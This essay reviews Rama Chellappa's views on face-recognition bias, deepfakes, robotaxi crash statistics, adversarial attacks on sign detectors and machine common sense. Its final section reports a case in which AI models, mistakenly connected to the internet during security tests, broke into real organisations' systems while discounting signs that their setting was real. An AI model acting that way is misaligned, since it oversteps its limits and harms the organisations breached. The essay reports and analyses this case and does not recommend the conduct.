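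Hair also affects recognition itself. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) found that women's higher error rates largely disappeared when the test pictures were balanced for how much hair covered the face. It adds that NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition software, did not analyse causes in its report on demographic differences.

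Racial differences in accuracy are harder to explain away. Perona and Balakrishnan later used the experimental method that Chellappa cites against *Gender Shades* to test face recognition, the task that matters most for policing. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), which used 48,000 pairs of artificial faces, reports that three algorithms from academic research were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones.

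### Reducing the bias

Chellappa acknowledges that recognition systems can be biased. He says *Gender Shades* prompted his group to examine its own system, and they found that it worked better for men than for women and that its performance varied with skin tone. The group then used two methods to reduce the differences.

One was adversarial training. In work on bias, this usually means adding a second network that tries to guess a person's gender or skin tone from the feature vector. Engineers train the main network to recognise people while making the second network fail. In simplified form, the main network minimises

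L(identity) − λ L(attribute),

where the first term measures its mistakes about who people are, the second measures the other network's mistakes about gender or skin tone, and λ sets how much the second term counts. A larger λ removes more of this information from the vector. But gender and skin tone also help to tell people apart, so removing them can make recognition less accurate.

The other method was knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. This lets engineers keep much of what a strong system has learned while training the new network to treat groups more equally. Chellappa prefers to start from the best available system because, he says, a network built from scratch may never perform as well.

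He thinks no single feature should dominate the result, just as one loud, opinionated person should not dominate a conversation among five. He told Singularity Radio that the only way to avoid every error is to make no decisions, so he would disclose the bias that remains and leave the final decision to a person.

That is reasonable, but he described the methods without saying how much they reduced bias or accuracy. A buyer would need both numbers for each group, because two groups can end up with equal error rates either when the system improves for one or when it gets worse for the other.

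### Is an algorithm easier to audit than a person?

Chellappa's main defence of AI against the charge of bias is that an algorithm is easier to examine than a person. "I can't even measure anything with human bias," he told AI Decodes the System.

IBM's classifier gives him some support. It misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women in spring 2017. When Muthukumar's team tested the version available in August 2018, the error rate was 17.5%. The datasets were not identical, but they were similar enough to suggest a large improvement. Few institutions could halve their employees' bias that quickly. The new version still made more than ten times as many errors on dark-skinned women as on light-skinned women.

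The same history shows that companies may not measure a fault, at least publicly, even when they could. In 2017, none of the three companies reported results on established tests of gender classification in its documentation, and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy. Outside researchers had to build a new dataset to find the problem. Chellappa says some companies then improved their software and others withdrew it, so the correction came after bad publicity.

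Researchers also need access to the algorithms they study. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided commercial systems partly because a company can change them without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. People wrongly identified in a police search usually don't have the algorithm, so they can't probe it as easily as someone who does.

The claim about people is too strong as well. Phillips and colleagues, including Chellappa, measured human errors on faces. When examiners looked at photographs of two different people, they declared with high confidence that the two were the same person 0.9% of the time. The same kind of test with faces from several groups would measure examiners' bias. Economists have measured employers' bias in a similar way, by sending them job applications that differ only in whether the name sounds white or Black.

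People are harder to correct than programs, and also harder to test, since they get tired, may notice that they are in an experiment and can't answer a million questions overnight. Chellappa's argument supports preferring an algorithm to a person only if somebody has audited the algorithm.

### Consent and the Maryland bill

More accurate recognition would not solve the privacy problem, because a system that recognised everyone equally well would be fairer but also better at tracking people. When Steven Parton of Singularity Radio asked about governments using face recognition for surveillance, Chellappa said he was concerned, but then talked about bias.

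On privacy, Chellappa generally advises people to be careful about what they share. He gives a supermarket his phone number because he knows he gets cheaper strawberries in return, but he wouldn't give a stranger his Social Security number. He told AI Decodes the System that nobody will take such information from people who don't hand it over.

This advice doesn't work well for faces, which are harder to keep secret than a number. People show their faces whenever they go outside, and friends or employers may put their photographs online. Chellappa acknowledges in the same interview that some developers have collected faces from the web without asking for consent, and that this has got them into legal trouble. He wants developers to disclose what data they used and how they collected it. That would help regulators and buyers, but it wouldn't mean that the people in the photographs had consented.

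Artificial faces reduce the number of real faces that researchers need, but do not eliminate the need. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that a test set of artificial faces shows no real people, so nobody's privacy is at risk. However, their generator was trained on photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr.

Face recognition errors matter more when police use the software. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 investigation which found that police face recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans, and that African Americans were more likely than others to be the subject of a search. A group that police search for more often will suffer more false matches even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. If the software is also less accurate for that group, the two effects multiply.

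Chellappa says chapter 3 of the book discusses the regulation of face recognition. He served on a committee that the Maryland state senator Charles Sydnor set up to work on it, alongside police chiefs and representatives of the American Civil Liberties Union and of state prosecutors. The committee produced a bill, but it had not passed when Chellappa described it in the interview released in January 2023. He thought one obstacle was disagreement over whether to allow audits of how police use the technology, and he expected the bill to need several attempts. At that time there was no federal law on face recognition, and cities were making their own rules.

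The dispute over audits complicates his argument about algorithms and people. If outsiders have no legal right to inspect police systems, the public can't benefit from those systems being easy to inspect.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. It is unclear what the book says about deepfakes, and Huntington doesn't mention them. The listing for another podcast episode, *Can We Trust AI? with Rama Chellappa*, includes deepfakes on TikTok among the topics that Chellappa and the host discussed, but doesn't give his views.

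On the podcast Mindworks, Laura Cassani explains that a deepfake can be entirely synthetic or can alter part of a real video, for example by swapping in another person's face or replacing a frown with a smile. Another guest mentions a fake picture of the singer Katy Perry at the Met Gala that fooled Perry's mother.

Many deepfakes have come from generative adversarial networks, the type of generator that Balakrishnan's team used. One network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until the fakes are hard to spot. In 2020, the team asked people to rate the realism of its artificial faces, and fewer than 10% of the ratings were "fake" or "likely fake".

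Detection software is usually a classifier trained on real and fake examples. It may learn to spot small flaws that a particular generator leaves, such as odd textures or mismatched lighting, and then miss fakes from a newer generator that doesn't produce them. This is another case of domain shift, so a detector's score on old fakes is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones.

An alternative is to record where genuine pictures come from. The University of Maryland's *Computer Scientist Nirupam Roy Answers Questions About Deepfakes* describes the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose system tracks when someone took an image and whether anyone has edited it. Roy notes that this requires devices to follow a common standard, which is difficult because so many kinds of device take pictures. Until most devices follow one, many genuine photographs will lack a record, so a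 missing record won't prove that a picture is fake.

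## Self-driving cars and the limits of machine reasoning

Like a face recognition system, a driverless car extracts information from images, but it has to act on the result at once. Chellappa has followed the problem for most of his career. He told Singularity Radio that in the early 1980s one of his mentors imagined putting cameras in a car and having it drive around the campus. The idea became the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a mainly military project with sensors so bulky that only a large vehicle could carry them.

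Chellappa regards a car that can drive itself everywhere as a distant goal. He said a system that works in Phoenix may not work in Hong Kong, or in London, where people drive on the other side of the road. Moving a system to a new city is another example of domain shift.

Engineers grade automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety explains the relevant levels in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A Level 2 car can steer and brake, but its driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under set conditions, such as certain streets and weather. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere, and nobody has built one. Chellappa's doubts about a car that can drive itself on any road have therefore held up, although Level 4 taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

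### What the pursuit has produced

Chellappa argues for pursuing full automation because the attempt produces useful features before it succeeds. He credits it with warnings about cars in the next lane, alerts before a collision, and reversing cameras that draw a box around a pedestrian. He told AI Decodes the System about test-driving a car that steered itself back whenever he left his lane without signalling, which he did several times for fun. When the salesperson then suggested accelerating towards the car in front to see the automatic braking work, Chellappa declined because he had "not tested that yet".

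These features do prevent crashes. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, estimates that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Those make up about a quarter of all crashes, so the feature would prevent roughly one crash in eight if every car had it. Waymo cites the figure to make its own product look better by comparison, so it has no reason to exaggerate it. It is harder to say whether the goal of full automation deserves the credit, since carmakers had good reasons to develop better brakes anyway.

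Chellappa also has evidence that drivers need help. In the mid-1990s he worked on a study for the Department of Transportation that used a dashboard camera to record where drivers looked. He recalls that they had their eyes on the road only 20% of the time. That supports automatic braking, but it also counts against Level 2 cars, which rely on the same drivers to supervise the machine. Supervising is duller than driving, and IIHS warns that drivers' attention wanes and that many trust the technology too much.

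### Sharing the road

Chellappa worries most about the period when some cars drive themselves and others don't. He likes to drive and says he would keep doing so even if his insurance cost more. At 65 miles an hour there is little room for mistakes, and he expects "some kind of confusion" when automated cars and human drivers have to anticipate each other's lane changes. If all cars were automated, they could travel inches apart, but he sees no easy way to make that change because the whole country would have to switch at once.

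He thought automation might come first to large trucks on freeways, where traffic is more orderly. They would transfer their cargo to smaller trucks outside the city. Waymo instead started its taxi service on city streets, where traffic is more complicated but slower.

The book also includes a personal test from Tom Strat, a computer-vision specialist who managed the DARPA Grand Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles. According to Chellappa on AI Decodes the System, Strat measures his confidence in an automated car by how long he would close his eyes while it drove. His answer was a few seconds, and a car on a freeway travels about 95 feet each second.

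It is a good test of trust, but not of safety. Chellappa similarly admits that he likes to see a grey-haired pilot on a long flight, even though he knows that computers do most of the flying. Many people have since gone much further than Strat. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. Those passengers could close their eyes for the whole trip. Neither their willingness to ride nor Strat's caution a few years earlier proves whether the cars are safe.

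### One lamppost against thousands of deaths

Chellappa complains that people hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard than human drivers. Thousands die in ordinary car accidents every year, he told Singularity Radio, but when an autonomous car hits a lamppost, everyone is shocked. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety officials, now makes the same point. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he objects that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human drivers' record.

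Chellappa is right about the headlines, but deaths need to be compared per mile driven. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. If 30,000 to 40,000 people die on the roads each year, as Chellappa says, that is one death for every 80 to 107 million miles. Waymo's cars covered only about a third of a million miles without a driver in 2021, the year before the book came out. That record was too short to show whether they would kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, so the evidence did not yet support his complaint.

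Crash rates matter just as much when crash totals make self-driving cars look worse. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the company added cars, while its crashes per mile fell.

Even crash rates can mislead if one counts crashes and the other counts the vehicles involved. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. A company that records its own cars' crashes is counting vehicles, so the rate for human drivers must count them too. Otherwise people will look almost twice as safe as they are.

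A fair comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates must also match the type of road and the severity of the crash. City streets have more junctions than freeways, and dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones. Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report nearly any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers don't report about half of their crashes, or about a third of those that injure someone.

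### Waymo's record

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who work for IIHS rather than a robotaxi company, tried to make the comparison fair. They took the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and read the description of each remaining crash to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes for only 159 of 736 crashes, even though they counted every "maybe" as a yes. Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

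Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that time, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but that result is based on two crashes.

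Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles on surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The independent study found 81% fewer injury crashes. The two sources agree on the reduction, but not on the rates behind it:

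| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars (IIHS) | Human drivers (IIHS) | Waymo cars (Waymo) | Human drivers (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| All areas | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo's crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is five times that of IIHS. The company adds an estimate for crashes that people never report, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, which tend to be riskier. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they make Waymo look better. A harsher test compares the company's higher figures for its own cars with the lower IIHS figures for people. Waymo's crash rate is still 47% to 63% lower in each of the four cities. The size of the gap depends on the method, but it is hard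 to find a method that shows human drivers to be safer.

Some of the advantage has little to do with driving skill. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so the two groups probably drove on somewhat different roads. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not make a car "safe".

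Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles for anyone to conclude much about deaths. At the human rate in the study, they would have had about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. They had none, which could easily be luck. Waymo itself says it has not yet driven far enough to assess deaths separately.

The results are mildly encouraging on Chellappa's worry about shared roads. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes involving a Waymo car, the other vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice. Waymo cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were, though with so few crashes the true difference could be zero. The 13-to-2 split doesn't by itself show that robotaxis brake in ways that surprise people behind them. None of this tests the case he had in mind, because the study included no freeway driving.

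The evidence also depends on Waymo's voluntary disclosures. Federal rules require robotaxi operators to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. The IIHS researchers could assess the crashes independently but had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. Their result does not measure the safety of Waymo's competitors, or of a Tesla that its owner is supposed to supervise.

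### Two serious failures

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

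A human driver who sees something moving into the road will slow down before deciding what it is. Chellappa means this kind of ability when he talks about common sense, and Uber's programmers had not provided a substitute for it.

The car had a human in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little to keep its test drivers alert. This is a difficult case for Chellappa's condition that a person should make the final decision. The driver had full authority to brake but wasn't paying attention, a failure his own study of drivers' eyes would have predicted.

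The second failure began in October 2023, when another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Crash statistics for robotaxis start with reports like these, so their accuracy depends on companies fully disclosing serious crashes.

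### Fooling a car on purpose

Crash rates in ordinary traffic don't measure how a self-driving car would cope with someone trying to make it fail. When Singularity Radio asked Chellappa about regulation, he brought up hackers who might make a car turn the wrong way, and said researchers were working on the problem.

In an adversarial attack on a road-sign detector, the attacker starts with a picture of a stop sign, x, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and its correct label, y. The attacker then looks for a change, d, that makes the detector's loss, L(x + d, y), as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than a small limit, e.

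Small changes to a picture can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. A simple stop-sign detector might compute a weighted sum z of 10,000 pixel brightnesses, each between 0 and 1, with every weight either 0.02 or −0.02. If z is 1.5 for the original picture, the sigmoid function converts it to an 82% probability of a stop sign. An attacker could change every pixel by 0.01, too little for most people to notice, always in the direction that lowers z. The total change is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2, so z falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move z by about 0.02.

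A deep network is more complex than a single weighted sum, but an attacker can work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel with the same calculus that engineers use in training to adjust the weights for a fixed set of pictures. The attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the picture instead.

On a real street, an attacker would have to alter the sign, perhaps with stickers, and the trick would have to work from different distances and angles. A car may also have a map that records the stop sign, so misreading the sign need not cause a crash.

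Adversarial training is one defence. The name also covers the method that Chellappa's group used against bias, in which two networks compete, but against attacks it means training on altered pictures. For each training picture, the computer finds the worst change within the limit and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered version. In symbols, engineers choose the weights that minimise the average of

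max L(x + d, y), over all d no larger than e.

Training a network on altered pictures protects it only partly. A network that has learned to resist faint changes across the whole picture may still fail when someone puts a small, bright sticker on a sign. This training also takes much longer, because the computer has to work out a new attack for every picture, and it often makes the network less accurate on unaltered ones. Disclosing a known weakness is also harder than warning drivers about rain, because the disclosure may help an attacker.

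### The curious toddler

On Singularity Radio, Chellappa compared general AI, a system that could handle any intellectual task, to a car that can drive itself anywhere. He said both are worth striving for, and that getting 90% of the way would already help a great deal. In his view, machines lack common sense, which evolution has given people over many generations and which lets them react to danger without being able to explain how.

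The book describes AI as closer to a "curious toddler" than to a "silver-haired genius planning world domination", a line that Huntington quotes and considers still apt. In 2023 Chellappa explained the comparison by citing AI's weak common sense and weak "what if" reasoning, and said he saw no path to AI running amok with the technology then known.

The claim about reasoning now looks wrong. Mathematicians ask "what if" whenever they suppose that a statement is true and work out what would follow, and AI has now found proofs that most professors could not. In November 2026, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. A month earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman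 and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had overturned two standard assumptions in computer science, including one about how quickly a computer can tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. An AI model from Anthropic found the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened.

Chellappa's point about common sense has held up better. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Small, scattered errors would produce about that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get five independent tries in a row right only 86% of the time. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning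 helped much less with pictures than with text.

The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so its failure rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use. It also tested general models, not the specialised systems in cars. Still, these models can prove theorems but misread a picture, which is nearly the reverse of a toddler, who sees well but reasons poorly. Their abilities therefore don't fit on a single scale from toddler to genius.

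The reassurance Chellappa drew from the comparison is the weakest part of his argument, because it assumes that a system without common sense will also be too limited to do much harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

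In those cases, systems did real damage outside the limits their makers had intended, with great technical skill but poor judgement about the situation they were in. Human error opened the way, and nothing in the cases resembles a plan for world domination. But if such damage counts as running amok, there was a path to it, and the systems' lack of common sense was part of it. Chellappa had limited his statement to the technology known in 2023, so he was not ruling this out for later systems.
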